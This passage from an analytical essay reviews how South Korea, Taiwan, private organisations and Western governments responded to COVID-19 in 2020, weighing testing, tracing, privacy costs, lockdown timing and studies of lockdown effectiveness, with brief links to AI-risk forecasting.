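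South Korea already had a test, but it had two stages and took 24 hours. KCDC (2020) announced on 30 January that a new six-hour test would reach 18 regional public laboratories the next day. The agency also shared its method so that companies could develop kits faster. On 4 February, eight days after the meeting, the government authorised a kit from Kogene Biotech, the only company whose test worked at first. Within days, 47 private medical institutions were using authorised kits, and testing capacity had grown from about 2,000 a day to 20,000. The government authorised a second company's kit on 12 February.

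South Korea and the United States both authorised their first tests on 4 February, but the American test, a CDC kit, soon failed. South Korea's advantage was that it had asked many companies for tests and brought in private laboratories before it needed them, so one bad kit would have done less damage.

Approving tests quickly risked letting through an inaccurate one. Lee Hyukmin, who led the coronavirus task force of South Korea's society for laboratory medicine, accepted that a kit approved in a week would not be as good as one that had gone through a year of trials. To limit the risk, officials checked that laboratories got the same results as the government on an initial set of patient samples.

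South Korea was slower to act at the border. Ko, Park and Lim (2022), in *Data Governance and Trust*, write that the government at first hesitated to require travellers from high-risk countries to quarantine. By 30 January the KCDC was investigating 2,991 people who had arrived from Wuhan, but 1,433 of them had already left the country and it was still looking for another 398.

### The outbreak in Daegu

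In mid-February cases surged among members of Shincheonji, a secretive church, in the southeastern city of Daegu. By the end of the month South Korea looked likely to become the next centre of the epidemic after China. On 26 February the city said it would test every member of the church, including those without symptoms. By 10 March it had tested almost all the 10,000 local members, and about 40% had the virus.

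New cases in South Korea fell from 909 a day at the end of February to 93 on 18 March. If they had doubled every three days, as they did in Europe, they would have grown about 64-fold. Part of this success may have been luck, because an outbreak concentrated in one organisation is easier to trace than one scattered across a city. But officials could trace it only because they had the tests. Seven weeks after the railway station meeting, South Korea had run more than 290,000 tests, about 30 times as many per person as the United States.

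South Korea restricted gatherings and some businesses and relied on tracing people who had been near a patient, but it never ordered its whole population to stay at home. Investigators interviewed patients and could check their answers against card payments, public transport records, security cameras and phone data. The phone data showed who had been near a particular phone mast, and in central Seoul the masts are only 50 to 100 metres apart.

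South Korea's system for combining phone and card data in near real time drew much attention abroad, but it started on 26 March, after the outbreak in Daegu had subsided. It therefore cannot explain how the country controlled that outbreak, although investigators already had the legal power to demand such data.

Tracing was harder in May, after an outbreak in nightclubs in Itaewon, a district of Seoul. Investigators could reach only 2,032 of 4,961 people by phone. Visitors had filled in the clubs' lists by hand, and some from sexual minorities had given false details for fear of being outed. The authorities collected phone mast data to find visitors, and in June they introduced electronic visitor logs. The cluster ended at 277 cases, according to the agency's year-end figures.

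### What SARS and MERS had changed

South Korea had a MERS outbreak in 2015 that infected 186 people and killed 38. Critics attacked the government for responding slowly and for secrecy, including initially refusing to name the hospitals that had treated patients. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* describes how a parliamentary committee held nine hearings during the outbreak and then called for reform.

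Taiwan had reformed earlier. The Ministry of Health and Welfare's *SARS experience* (2020) says Taiwan had no mechanism for coordinating its agencies when SARS arrived. Taiwan then changed the law, opened a permanent National Health Command Center in January 2005 and began holding regular outbreak drills. The table compares what the two governments had in place by 2020.

| | Taiwan | South Korea |
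|---|---|---|
| Command | A command centre whose head can direct government agencies, state companies and private organisations | A stronger disease agency with emergency operations centres that work around the clock |
| Investigators | Local health and civil affairs staff who monitor people in quarantine | More than 30 in the health ministry, and others in every province |
| Supplies | A legal duty on the central government to stockpile medicines and protective equipment | An emergency procedure for authorising new tests |
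| Personal data | Electronic insurance records that officials could link to travel records | Power to collect location and other personal data without consent, and a duty to publish patients' movements |

The figure for South Korean investigators comes from *Strengthening epidemiologic investigation of infectious diseases in Korea*. South Korea created the emergency procedure for tests because, during MERS, hospitals had no approved test and had to use products sold only for research. It first used the procedure in 2016, for the Zika virus, and took about 60 days to bring in private laboratories, compared with ten days in 2020.

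Both governments' reforms had mostly addressed problems from earlier outbreaks. *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* (Shin and Ki, 2026) lists many changes that South Korea made to its laws after MERS, but none on stockpiling or buying medical supplies. The country had a mask shortage in 2020, and it had no legal basis for buying vaccines still in development until after the pandemic began.

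### Tests, cases and deaths in 2020

The totals below come from the disease control agencies of Taiwan (Taiwan CDC, 2020) and South Korea (now called KDCA). The Taiwanese testing figure comes from Lo and colleagues and covers tests only up to 30 November.

| | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 23 million | 52 million |
| Tests | 110,685 | 4,269,318 |
| Confirmed cases | 799 | 61,769 |
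| Deaths | 7 | 917 |
| Deaths per million people | 0.3 | 18 |

England, with a slightly larger population than South Korea, had about 48,600 deaths by 1 July alone.

South Korea ran about 17 times as many tests per person as Taiwan, so mass testing was not the only way to do well. Taiwan needed fewer tests because it had little local spread. Only 56 of its 799 cases were infected locally, and Taiwan Today reports that it went 253 days, from mid-April to December, without a new local infection. With so few tests, Taiwan probably missed some mild cases, but a large hidden epidemic would have filled its hospitals.

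South Korea controlled the virus less completely than Taiwan did. It had a second wave in August and a third that winter, and on 1 January 2021 it reported 1,029 new cases, more than on the worst day of the Daegu outbreak.

Geography made it easier for Taiwan and South Korea to control who came in. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border, with North Korea, is closed to ordinary travel. But Britain is an island too, so this advantage only helps if a government uses it to control entry.

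### The cost to privacy

South Korean authorities at first published patients' movements in great detail, often with their age, sex and occupation or neighbourhood. They left out full names, but people could sometimes work out who a patient was, and some patients faced public ridicule. Shops and restaurants on the published routes lost customers. On 9 March the country's human rights commission cited a survey in which people feared exposure and stigma more than the disease. It warned that such fear could discourage people from getting tested, which would have undermined the strategy. Five days later, the disease agency issued guidelines that narrowed what should be published.

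Ko and colleagues note that parliament passed the disclosure rule in about a month during the MERS outbreak, which left too little time to debate privacy. Activists also challenged the collection of phone data in Itaewon. The Constitutional Court rejected a complaint about it in April 2024, according to a case summary from ELTE, a university in Budapest.

Taiwan was intrusive too. The cruise ship *Diamond Princess* stopped there for a day on 31 January, shortly before doctors found an outbreak on board. *Containing COVID-19 Among 627,386 Persons in Contact With the Diamond Princess* describes how the authorities used phone location data to identify everyone who might have been near its passengers, about one resident in 37, and sent them health advice by text message. By the end of February they had tested 67 of these people and found no infections. Taiwan also tracked quarantined people by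 phone, and Taipei published the names of three who had gone missing. People who spread false news about the epidemic could be fined up to $100,000. This was a risky power to use during an outbreak, since police in Wuhan had just reprimanded Li Wenliang for a supposed rumour that was largely true.

Most Taiwanese seem to have accepted the measures. In a poll in mid-February, when Taiwan had no more than 30 confirmed cases, more than 80% approved of the health minister's handling of the crisis. Voters can evidently reward prevention before a disaster happens. Memories of SARS probably made the danger easier to imagine in Taiwan than in countries that had escaped that epidemic.

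### A slow start on vaccines

Neither government obtained vaccines as quickly as it had responded in January. On 30 December 2020, three weeks after Britain began vaccinating, Taiwan's CDC was still negotiating for nearly 20 million doses and expected the first in March at the earliest. By December 2021 Taiwan had recorded 14,599 local cases and 850 deaths, according to Taiwan News. More than 99% of those deaths came after 2020, the year for which Taiwan was so widely praised. Earlier vaccination would presumably have prevented some of them.

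South Korea authorised its first vaccine on 10 February 2021 and began vaccinating that month, according to Nham, Song and colleagues in *COVID-19 Vaccination in Korea*. In April its vaccination rate was still among the lowest in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Kang reported in *Lowest COVID-19 Vaccination Rate Among OECD Countries* that the opposition blamed the government for failing to secure enough doses. The opposition also criticised the government for appointing Ki Moran, who co-wrote the 2026 review of Korean law, as a presidential adviser, because Ki had said that vaccines were not urgent.

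That view was easier to hold in a country with so few deaths, where success against the first waves may have made waiting look safe. Officials had also gained no practice during MERS in buying a vaccine before anyone knew whether it worked. South Korea caught up quickly once it had supplies, and 70% of its people had received a first dose by September. A directive to speed up decisions on new vaccines followed in January 2026, according to Asia Economy's *Accepting Board of Audit and Inspection's COVID-19 Findings*.

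## Companies, leagues and universities that acted before governments

In February and March 2020, some private organisations in Europe and the United States cancelled events, closed offices or stopped classes before any law required it. A few went further than health officials thought necessary. Others acted less independently than it appeared, because they were following official advice that governments had not yet made mandatory.

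### The Mobile World Congress

The Mobile World Congress, a trade show for the phone industry, brings more than 100,000 people to Barcelona each February. In recent years 5,000 to 6,000 of them had come from China. On 29 January 2020 its organiser, an industry association, the GSMA, said the show would go ahead, according to the technology magazine Verdict. The GSMA barred visitors from Hubei and required others from China to prove they had been outside the country for two weeks. Ericsson, Sony, Intel and Amazon pulled out anyway. After Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone, BT and Nokia also withdrew, the GSMA cancelled the show on 12 February, twelve days before it was due to open.

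Most health officials saw no need to cancel large gatherings. Rubio, Busvine and Rosemain (2020) reported for Reuters that the WHO was not asking anyone to do so, because it had no evidence of community spread outside China. Spain had two confirmed cases, both contracted abroad. The next day the Spanish government said there were no public health grounds for cancelling such events (La Moncloa, *Government sympathises with those affected*, 2020).

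The GSMA gave more than one reason for cancelling. Its official notice, *GSMA Statement on MWC Barcelona 2020* (2020), praised Barcelona's "safe and healthy environment" and cited worldwide concern and problems with travel. Two days later its marketing chief said that health had been the "one definitive factor" and that money had nothing to do with it. *There will be MWC in Barcelona next year* (Pressman, 2020) adds that the European Union's disease control agency had recently advised that large events could spread the virus. The order of events suggests that exhibitors forced the decision by withdrawing. Each had to decide only about its own staff, and each withdrawal left the others with fewer customers to meet.

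The GSMA had a financial reason to wait for the government. *Coronvirus Led to Cancellation of Telecoms Meeting, but Insurance Cover Is Excluded* (Binnie, 2020) reported that the standard insurance for exhibitors did not cover infectious disease unless health authorities restricted travel. An insurance broker told Reuters that insurers were unlikely to pay organisers who made their own commercial decision to cancel. Spain's reassurances therefore made cancelling more expensive. The reassurances were also soon out of date, because Milan closed its bars on 23 February, the day before the show would have opened.

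### Technology companies and the University of Washington

On 2 March Twitter and Square, a payments company with the same chief executive, "strongly encouraged" their roughly 9,000 employees worldwide to work from home, Abril (2020) reported in Fortune. Six days earlier, Messonnier had suggested that American workers find out whether they could work from home. On 11 March Twitter required nearly all its staff to do so, according to Axios's *Twitter mandates all employees work from home* (2020).

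Seattle's employers had unusually good information. On 25 February the heads of some of the region's largest companies met for dinner and saw Bedford's projections for the city. *Saving a city* (Fry, 2020) describes how many shook hands on arrival and how the projections shocked the group. Within a week they were holding regular crisis calls with county officials. Rivals such as Amazon and Microsoft agreed to adopt the same policies where they could, and officials told the companies about new measures before announcing them publicly.

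On 4 March the county health department recommended that employers let as many people as possible work from home (Public Health – Seattle & King County's *New Public Health Recommendations to Slow the Spread of Coronavirus* (2020)). Microsoft immediately told staff who could work from home to do so until 25 March, "consistent with King County guidance". Amazon announced a similar policy that night, and the two companies together had about 100,000 workers in the region, according to Cassidy (2020) in *The Future of Work*. Both companies acted before any order, but the journalist Charles Duhigg says in PBS's *Comparing the Pandemic Responses in New York and Seattle* (2020) that the head of the county government had personally asked them to send people home.

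The University of Washington went further than the county advised. On Friday 6 March, it became the first American university to announce an end to in-person classes (Young, 2020, *Universities in Washington State Halt In-Person Classes Over Coronavirus Concerns*). The change took effect on Monday and covered the last two weeks of the quarter. The county was not recommending school closures, because children rarely became seriously ill and closures would be hard on working parents. The university's president said in *To keep our community healthy* that the university had consulted public health officials and that its sports events would go ahead as scheduled.

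### Basketball and football

On 11 March, before the United States had declared a national emergency, the National Basketball Association suspended its season after Rudy Gobert of the Utah Jazz tested positive. Hours earlier, most team owners had been leaning towards playing in empty arenas, according to the Associated Press's *NBA suspends season until further notice over coronavirus* (2020). The same day, the county around Seattle banned all events of more than 250 people, including sport (King County, *Updated COVID-19 guidance for employees*, 2020).

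England's Premier League followed on 13 March. On 12 March, the British government decided against banning large sporting events for the time being, and the league planned to play that weekend's matches as normal. That evening, Arsenal announced that its manager, Mikel Arteta, had the virus. Both leagues changed their plans within a day of learning that someone in their sport was infected.

### How much behaviour changed without orders

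These organisations may have been unusual in acting before governments did. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) measured how much of the wider change in American behaviour came from legal orders. It used location data from about 45 million phones to count visits to more than 2.25 million businesses, mostly shops, restaurants and personal services. Visits fell by 60% between the start of March and the week of 12 April.

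Comparing places with and without stay-at-home orders would exaggerate the effect of the orders, because a growing outbreak both frightens customers and prompts governments to act. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared similar businesses in the same week and the same commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work, but under different rules. In the Quad Cities, for example, which straddle a state border, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois had a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa never did. The table shows how the estimated effect of an order shrinks as the comparison becomes fairer. The percentages are converted from the paper's regression results.

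| What the estimate takes into account | Effect of a stay-at-home order on visits |
|---|---|
| Each business's usual number of visits | 51% fewer |
| The above, plus local COVID-19 deaths | 42% fewer |
| The above, plus anything that affected the whole commuting zone that week | 7% fewer |

By the last estimate, orders explain only about a tenth of the total fall in visits. The result was almost the same whether the area across the border introduced an order later or never had one. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5%. Fear of infection seems to explain much of the rest, since visits fell further where more people had died. People also avoided crowded places. At the lowest point, visits were down by over 70% at the busiest businesses but only about 45% at the quietest.

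The study is less useful for judging governments because it counts any effect that was equal on both sides of a border as voluntary, including the effects of official warnings and the declaration of a national emergency. If the order in Illinois also alarmed people in Iowa, that effect counts as voluntary too. The results therefore show that people did not need to be compelled, but not that they would have stayed away without hearing from officials.

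Narrower orders had larger effects. Restrictions on restaurants and bars reduced visits to them by almost 30%, while visits to food shops rose by 27%. Goolsbee and Syverson also cite a study that attributed 60% of the fall in American employment to state policies, though some of that fall may have begun before the policies did. In *COVID-19: Lockdowns, Fatality Rates and GDP Growth* (2021), Michael König and Adalbert Winkler compared economic growth in 42 countries and found that either deaths or the strictness of lockdowns appeared to matter more, depending on the statistical method. The American finding about shops may not apply to whole economies, but it shows that many people were ready to protect themselves, which may also have slowed the epidemic.

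### Why some acted quickly and others carried on

Companies can act quickly in part because one person can make the decision. On Friday 28 February, François Locoh-Donou, the head of the Seattle technology company F5 Networks, learned that an employee had been in close contact with someone who had the virus. Over the weekend, F5 closed its office tower for cleaning and cancelled an investor event in New York. Its share price fell, and then the employee tested negative. For a couple of days, Locoh-Donou told Fry, "it looked like a bad decision". A mayor who closed a city on the same evidence would have faced far more criticism, from people who had not chosen to work for him.

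However, having one person in charge was not enough. The Cheltenham Festival, a British horse-racing meeting, went ahead from 10 to 13 March with total attendance of about 250,000. Its organisers could have cancelled it, but the government had not advised them to. If they had cancelled, they would have lost most of their income, while any infections from going ahead would mainly have harmed spectators and the people they met afterwards.

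How easily an institution could replace physical presence explains more. Technology companies could keep working from home, and some of them sold the tools for doing it. Microsoft was also rich enough to keep paying its cleaners and cafeteria staff while its campus was closed. The University of Washington could move classes online but not sport, which may be why it stopped in-person classes but continued to hold sports events.

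Starbucks, also based in Seattle, had more warning than most American companies because it had already closed 80% of its stores in China. When an employee at a Seattle store fell ill on 6 March, the company cleaned the store and reopened it within days. It switched mainly to drive-through service only later that month. By then, 37,400 people had signed a petition asking it to close its stores. Like Starbucks, Boeing needed people on site to make its products. It kept its local factories open until late March, when it suspended production after an employee died.

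This explanation fits Costco less well. The retailer told staff at its headquarters near Seattle to keep coming in, although many of them could presumably have worked from home. It dropped the requirement after one employee there died and others tested positive.

Private and public interests also overlapped more for some organisations than for others. An employer that prevents an office outbreak keeps its staff at work, as the health department argued when it asked companies to act. But the overlap is incomplete, because people don't fully count the harm of infecting others. Syverson told Chicago Booth, his business school, that people take precautions only until the inconvenience outweighs the benefit to themselves, so he thought there was a good economic case for restrictions beyond what they would choose.

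Cruise lines had a strong interest in keeping passengers healthy, and in February hundreds of people caught the virus aboard the *Diamond Princess*. Its operator, Princess Cruises, still kept other ships sailing until 12 March, by which time it had a second outbreak, on the *Grand Princess* off California. A cruise line that stops sailing has almost nothing left to sell. AI companies might have the same problem if the danger came from their main product.

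There is little sign in these cases that fear of legal liability made organisations act sooner, though it may have hurried some. In Barcelona, the insurance terms encouraged delay. A more common trigger was a known or suspected infection among an organisation's own people. The NBA, the Premier League and F5 acted when the virus seemed to have reached theirs, and Costco and Boeing changed course only after deaths. Most of these organisations were therefore no better than governments at acting on a distant threat. They were faster mainly because one possible infection alarmed them, whereas many governments waited for hospitals to fill.

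### Whether online forums saw the danger first

Some people remember online writers as recognising the threat before the authorities did. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this case on 30 March in *On "armchair epidemiology"* (2020). When a friend asked him about the virus on 4 February, he replied within two minutes that ordinary flu was a much greater risk. By the time of the essay, he wished he had listened to contrarian writers and technology investors on social media. He later stressed that many epidemiologists had also been right early, and that he had lost faith in agencies such as the CDC rather than in experts.

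A commenter, David Karger, objected that Aaronson had picked out the unconventional people who turned out to be right without counting those who turned out to be wrong. Aaronson answered that those who were wrong should lose credibility. That is fair, but applying it requires a list of people made before the outcome was known.

A stronger version of the claim concerns LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk that Yudkowsky founded. Its supposed early warning about COVID-19 is sometimes offered as a reason to trust its members on AI. The dates do not support this:

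| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–26 January | In a Morning Consult poll, 37% of Americans are very concerned about the virus spreading in the United States |
| 2 February | The New York Times reports that many leading experts expect a pandemic |
| Mid to late February | Posts on LessWrong begin to sound seriously worried |
| 25 February | Messonnier warns Americans to prepare for disruption |
| 28 February | The forum's most prominent early post tells readers to prepare |

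The comparison is imperfect, because telling a pollster that you are concerned requires no action, and some members may have prepared privately before anyone posted. But on 25 February, when members discussed when a rationality training organisation should cancel its workshops, the most popular answer relied on CDC guidance and recommended cancelling once officials had confirmed local spread and begun to announce measures such as school closures. The forum was ahead of most Western governments' actions, but not of what newspapers and health officials were already saying.

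Members of the rationalist community may still have been useful. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, later credited them with convincing him that Britain had to change its policy. This is evidence that he was reading them, but it doesn't show that they were first.

Aaronson's readers also described how hard it was to act on a warning they believed. One had reasoned that everyone in the United States would catch the virus and 1% would die, about 3 million people, but on 9 March publicly predicted 30,000 deaths because the larger number sounded crazy. Another suggested cancelling a large physics conference in mid-February. Several colleagues laughed, and the department head accused the reader of "fear-mongering".

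## Whether the spring lockdowns were slow or fast

Most Western governments were slow to act but moved quickly once they began. Italy went first in Europe. On 21 February 2020 its health authorities detected a cluster of infections around Codogno, in Lombardy, and within days they sealed off a group of northern towns. Schools closed nationwide on 5 March. On 9 March the prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, announced a national lockdown, which took effect the next day.

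Italy's 17-day response looks slow compared with the epidemic but fast compared with the usual pace of government. Infections that double every three days grow about fiftyfold in 17 days, and Italian hospital admissions were doubling at least that fast. But 17 days is very little time for a democracy to go from ordinary life to confining some 60 million people to their homes.

### How governments copied one another

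Other rich countries soon followed. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) covers 36 OECD countries from mid-January to the end of March. Within two weeks in March, almost 80% of them adopted the same four of the five kinds of measure tracked. School closures and bans on public events were among the most common. The countries differed widely in hospitals, population and outbreak size, so the dates of their measures should have varied more if each had acted on its own situation.

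The researchers estimated what made a country more likely to adopt a nationwide measure on any given day after its first case. Each earlier adoption in the same region raised the likelihood by about 32%, while the country's own death rate predicted little. More democratic countries were slower to close schools and workplaces but responded more strongly to what their neighbours did. Accounting for the WHO's announcement of a pandemic on 11 March did not change the main results.

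Some of the apparent imitation may have had other causes. Neighbouring countries exchange travellers, so their epidemics may have grown at similar times, and the official death counts in the model were late and incomplete. But it would be odd if governments had ignored Italy, since they could see from it both how bad the epidemic could get and that a democracy could order a lockdown.

Copying led some countries to act earlier in their own epidemics than Italy had. *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?* (Herby, Jonung and Hanke, 2024) found that none of 37 European countries had recorded more than one COVID-19 death per million people by the day its restrictions passed 60 points on a widely used index of strictness.

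One death per million can imply a large epidemic, even though it sounds early. On the assumptions used earlier for a single death, if infections double every three days, it implies about 12,800 infections per million people and about 128 deaths per million that a lockdown would come too late to prevent. If they double every six days, those figures are only about 1,100 and 11. We therefore can't tell from a low death count that a government acted in time unless we also know how fast the epidemic was growing.

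### The epidemic's pace and the usual pace of law

Congress acted far faster than usual in March 2020. On 27 March, two weeks after declaring a national emergency, Trump signed a relief act worth about $2 trillion, roughly a tenth of annual US economic output. Congress often takes months to agree on a routine budget.

Whether a government acts fast enough also depends on how quickly the epidemic is growing. The table shows how much a delay multiplies infections at three rates of growth.

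| Delay | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 6 days | Doubling every 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 5 times | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Two weeks | 25 times | 5 times | 2.2 times |
| Three weeks | 128 times | 11 times | 3.4 times |

The same three-week delay in locking down can be harmless or disastrous, depending on how fast demand for intensive care is growing. Suppose COVID-19 patients fill a tenth of a country's intensive care beds when its government starts to discuss a lockdown, and demand keeps growing for the three weeks it takes to act. If demand doubles every 12 days, these patients end up filling about a third of the beds. If it doubles every six days, they need slightly more beds than the country has, and if it doubles every three days, they need nearly 13 times as many.

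The response in the spring of 2020 can fairly be called both slow and fast. Governments worked far faster than usual, but the epidemic still outpaced most of them. Starting earlier would have helped more than speeding up the final decision, because most countries had made almost no use of February.

### How many deaths the measures prevented

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* that government measures in 11 countries had prevented 3.1 million deaths by 4 May (range 2.8 to 3.5 million). They inferred infections from deaths and assumed that R changed only on days when a government introduced a measure. R fell by 82%, from an average of 3.8 at the start to 0.66 by early May.

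The 3.1 million comes from comparing the fitted model with a simulation in which R never fell. The 11 countries have about 375 million people, so 3.1 million deaths would be about 0.8% of the population. If about 1% of infections are fatal, more than four fifths of the population would have caught the virus by early May. The simulation therefore assumes that people would have gone on meeting as usual while hundreds of thousands died. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledge that people would have changed their behaviour without orders, which makes the estimate too high, but the simulation also leaves out the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would have caused, which makes it too low. They call the simulation illustrative, and the 3.1 million is best read as an estimate of the deaths prevented by all the changes in behaviour, whether or not the law required them.

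The team also estimated that lockdowns alone cut transmission by 81%, but this claim is much weaker. Sweden had no lockdown, yet R fell below 1 there too. To fit the Swedish data, the model included an extra, country-specific effect for the last measure in each country. Critics who reran the team's code found that this produced an estimated 71% reduction in transmission from Sweden's ban on public events, compared with less than 2% from similar bans in the other ten countries. When they changed which Swedish measure counted as the last, most of the estimated reduction shifted to that measure. Governments had introduced their measures so close together that researchers could not tell from deaths alone which ones had worked. The critics did not doubt that the measures together had slowed the virus.

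Researchers can estimate the value of earlier action without separating the effects of individual measures. One study used a model of all 3,142 US counties to estimate daily changes in transmission between 15 March and 3 May 2020. It then simulated the epidemic with the same sequence of changes starting one or two weeks earlier.

| Start of the changes | Deaths avoided nationwide by 3 May | Deaths avoided in the New York area |
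|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 54%, or about 35,000 | 86% |
| Two weeks earlier | 89%, or about 58,000 | 98% |

The New York figures are about what a doubling time of two and a half days would produce. Growth was slower in most of the country, so a week's difference in timing mattered less there. Germany's epidemic was also growing quickly. According to *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review of transmission models, starting social distancing in Germany five days earlier or later changed total cases at least threefold.

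*Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, Johns Hopkins' appraisal of the American model, objected that the model lumps all measures together and applies mainly to dense cities. Like the English estimates, the model assumes that people's voluntary caution would also have come earlier, so a government could not have produced the whole benefit just by issuing an order a week sooner.

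### The case that the orders themselves did little

In *Did lockdowns work?*, Herby, Jonung and Hanke argue that compulsory measures added little to what people were already doing. They screened 19,646 studies and combined the results of 22. Eight of these compared places with stricter and looser rules. Their combined results implied that the average lockdown in Europe and the United States reduced COVID-19 deaths by 3.2% compared with recommendations alone, or by about 6,000 deaths in Europe and 4,000 in the United States by the end of June 2020. Studies of specific measures gave a larger reduction of 10.7%, or about 23,000 deaths in Europe and 16,000 in the United States.

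The 3.2% figure is less reliable than it looks. The eight results range from a 35% reduction in deaths to a 12% increase, and their simple average is a reduction of 8.9%. The 3.2% figure is lower because it gives more weight to studies with smaller statistical errors, and three of the eight carry about three quarters of the weight. Precise studies can still be biased. For instance, if governments tighten their rules where the epidemic is getting worse, strict rules will be associated with more deaths. Herby and colleagues think this problem is small because governments copied their neighbours more than they reacted to their own deaths.

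They also excluded studies that examined only the timing of lockdowns, because the benefit of a well-timed lockdown may be a poor guide to the benefit of an average one. This is reasonable for judging whether lockdowns, as they happened, were worthwhile. But the exclusion leaves out much of the evidence on whether governments should have acted sooner, so the small average effect doesn't show that delay was harmless.

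The 3.2% also doesn't compare a lockdown with doing nothing. The authors accept that some compulsory measures may have been necessary to prompt voluntary changes. They cite a British survey that was running on the day Johnson announced the lockdown. People who answered after the announcement were more worried about the pandemic than those who answered before it. As with the American phone data, studies that separate orders from voluntary caution can miss this effect.

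Jinjarak, Ahmed and colleagues, by contrast, found in *Accounting for Global COVID-19 Diffusion Patterns, January-April 2020* that policies slowed the growth in deaths and lowered the peak. Mader and Rüttenauer (2022) point out in *The Effects of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions on COVID-19 Mortality* that governments acted at such similar times in the first wave that it is hard to isolate the effects of their measures. Governments reacted faster by copying one another, but this also left researchers with few countries to compare.

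Comparisons with Sweden have not settled the question. Five studies estimated what a lockdown would have done there by combining data from countries that had one, weighted to resemble Sweden before the lockdowns began. All five found that a lockdown would have reduced infections or deaths, in one case cutting deaths by about 38%. Herby (2026), in *A Critique of Synthetic Control Method Studies on Covid-19 Policy*, objects that four of them matched the countries on only 13 to 25 days of data, too few to tell how widely the virus had already spread. The fifth used excess deaths over 20 weeks, most of which came before the epidemic.

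Herby tested the method by splitting Sweden into four parts according to the week of their winter school holidays. Families who went skiing in the Alps at the end of February brought home more infections than those who had gone earlier. No part of Sweden had a lockdown, yet the method found that not having one did great harm only in the part with late February holidays. Herby concludes that the method was measuring the effect of the ski trips. That is plausible, but a lockdown would have prevented more deaths where more people were already infected, so we shouldn't expect the same result in all four parts even if lockdowns work well.

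### Whether the reaction was excessive

Some critics think governments did too much in March 2020. Lars Jonung, who co-wrote the 2024 analysis, said that lockdowns were probably "the biggest policy mistake in modern times", according to *Lockdowns were a costly failure, finds new IEA book*, a press release from the Institute of Economic Affairs, the London think tank that published the team's book. These critics argue that frightened governments copied one another and adopted measures that had negligible health benefits and did enormous economic and social harm. Sebhatu and colleagues, who take no position on whether lockdowns work, also think imitation may have led some countries to act sooner than they needed to.

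The costs were certainly large, and people who count only the deaths prevented ignore them. But the argument depends on the benefits being as small as Herby and colleagues estimate, and on what people would have done without orders. If they would have stayed at home anyway, the orders prevented few deaths but also caused less of the economic damage than critics claim. Goolsbee and Syverson found that orders explained only about a tenth of the fall in visits to American businesses, which weakens both the claim that orders saved millions of lives and the claim that they wrecked the economy.

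Slowing the virus was worth more because vaccines later arrived. Atkeson and Kissler (2024) estimate that changes in behaviour and vaccination together saved nearly 800,000 American lives between February 2020 and February 2024. That was far more than many scientists had thought possible, according to the University of Colorado's *Social distancing plus vaccines prevented 800,000 COVID deaths, but at great cost*. Nobody locking down in March 2020 knew when a vaccine would come, so this benefit was partly luck. Atkeson and Kissler also argue that detailed real-time data would have made it possible to slow the virus at a lower cost, and that a country can gather such data in a crisis only if it has prepared beforehand.

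A reaction can be both late and excessive. A government that acts when few people are infected may be able to rely on tests, quarantine and advice, as Taiwan did. Once hospitals are filling, it has less time to find out whether milder measures would work, and it may choose the strongest ones available. In England, by the estimate described earlier, acting a week sooner could have nearly halved the time in lockdown. Delay may therefore have caused some of the harm that critics attribute to overreaction.

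### The late strong reaction

The force of the response surprised many people who had expected governments to fail. In *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a 2020 post on LessWrong, Sammy Martin, who writes about AI risk, thought the forum's members had been right to expect governments to be slow and incoherent, but had underestimated how hard people would fight the virus once it was close. ("X-risks" are existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future.)

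Martin called this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, from a line of joke Latin in Terry Pratchett's novel *The Last Hero* that means "We who are about to die don't want to." The effect is a forceful response that begins only when danger is imminent and depends little on planning. Martin thought that governments and individuals reliably react this way but can't keep it up once the threat no longer seems close.

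The evidence was mainly a list of failed predictions:

- On 1 March Wei Dai, a well-known member of the forum, predicted that between 190 and 760 million people would eventually die. Forecasters at the company Good Judgment later put the chance of more than 80 million deaths at 1%.
- On 19 March the economist Robin Hanson warned that most governments should not have high hopes if they copied only "a few surface features" of China's policy. Two months later, countries such as Germany and New Zealand had suppressed the virus by copying only part of it.
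- Government modellers expected London to run out of intensive care beds, which it did not.
- Behavioural scientists advising the British government doubted that people would obey a strict lockdown. More people complied than they had expected.

Tara Kirk Sell, a researcher on pandemic preparedness, also said that she had not had much faith in stay-at-home orders in the United States and that their apparent success surprised her. Yudkowsky did not foresee the lockdowns either.

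Some of these predictions also failed partly because early data overstated how many infected people would need hospital care. The data suggested 10% to 20% across all ages, but Martin later put the British figure at about 2.3%. Forecasters who expected hospitals to collapse therefore predicted too many deaths, even if they understood governments well. Martin replies that this error can't explain wrong predictions about how many people would catch the virus or which measures governments would take.

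A list of failures also leaves out the forecasters who were right. By Martin's own account, experienced forecasters and the prediction site Metaculus had consistently predicted fewer than 10 million deaths. The late strong reaction surprised people who had concluded that institutions were hopeless, but evidently not everyone who was forecasting carefully.

Martin also thought the reaction's success depended on the virus. In his view, the same late response would have worked very well with a starting R of 1.5 to 2 but failed with an R of 8. The European estimates give a rough idea of why. Measures and caution together reduced R by about 82%, from 3.8 to 0.66. The same reduction would lower an R of 2 to about 0.35, and infections would fall quickly, but it would lower an R of 8 only to about 1.4, so the epidemic would keep growing even under lockdown.

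### How fear may have held R near 1

In countries without a well-organised response, R often settled close to 1 after the first wave. There is no biological reason for it to stop there. Building on a suggestion from the blog Slate Star Codex, Martin attributes the pattern to people behaving like a thermostat, staying at home when cases rose and going out again when they fell.

As an invented example, suppose R would be 3 if people behaved normally, but every 100 daily deaths make people cautious enough to reduce R by 0.5.

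1. At 200 deaths a day, R is 2 and the epidemic grows.
2. At 600 deaths a day, R is 0 and it shrinks.
3. At 400 deaths a day, R is exactly 1, so the number of deaths stays the same.

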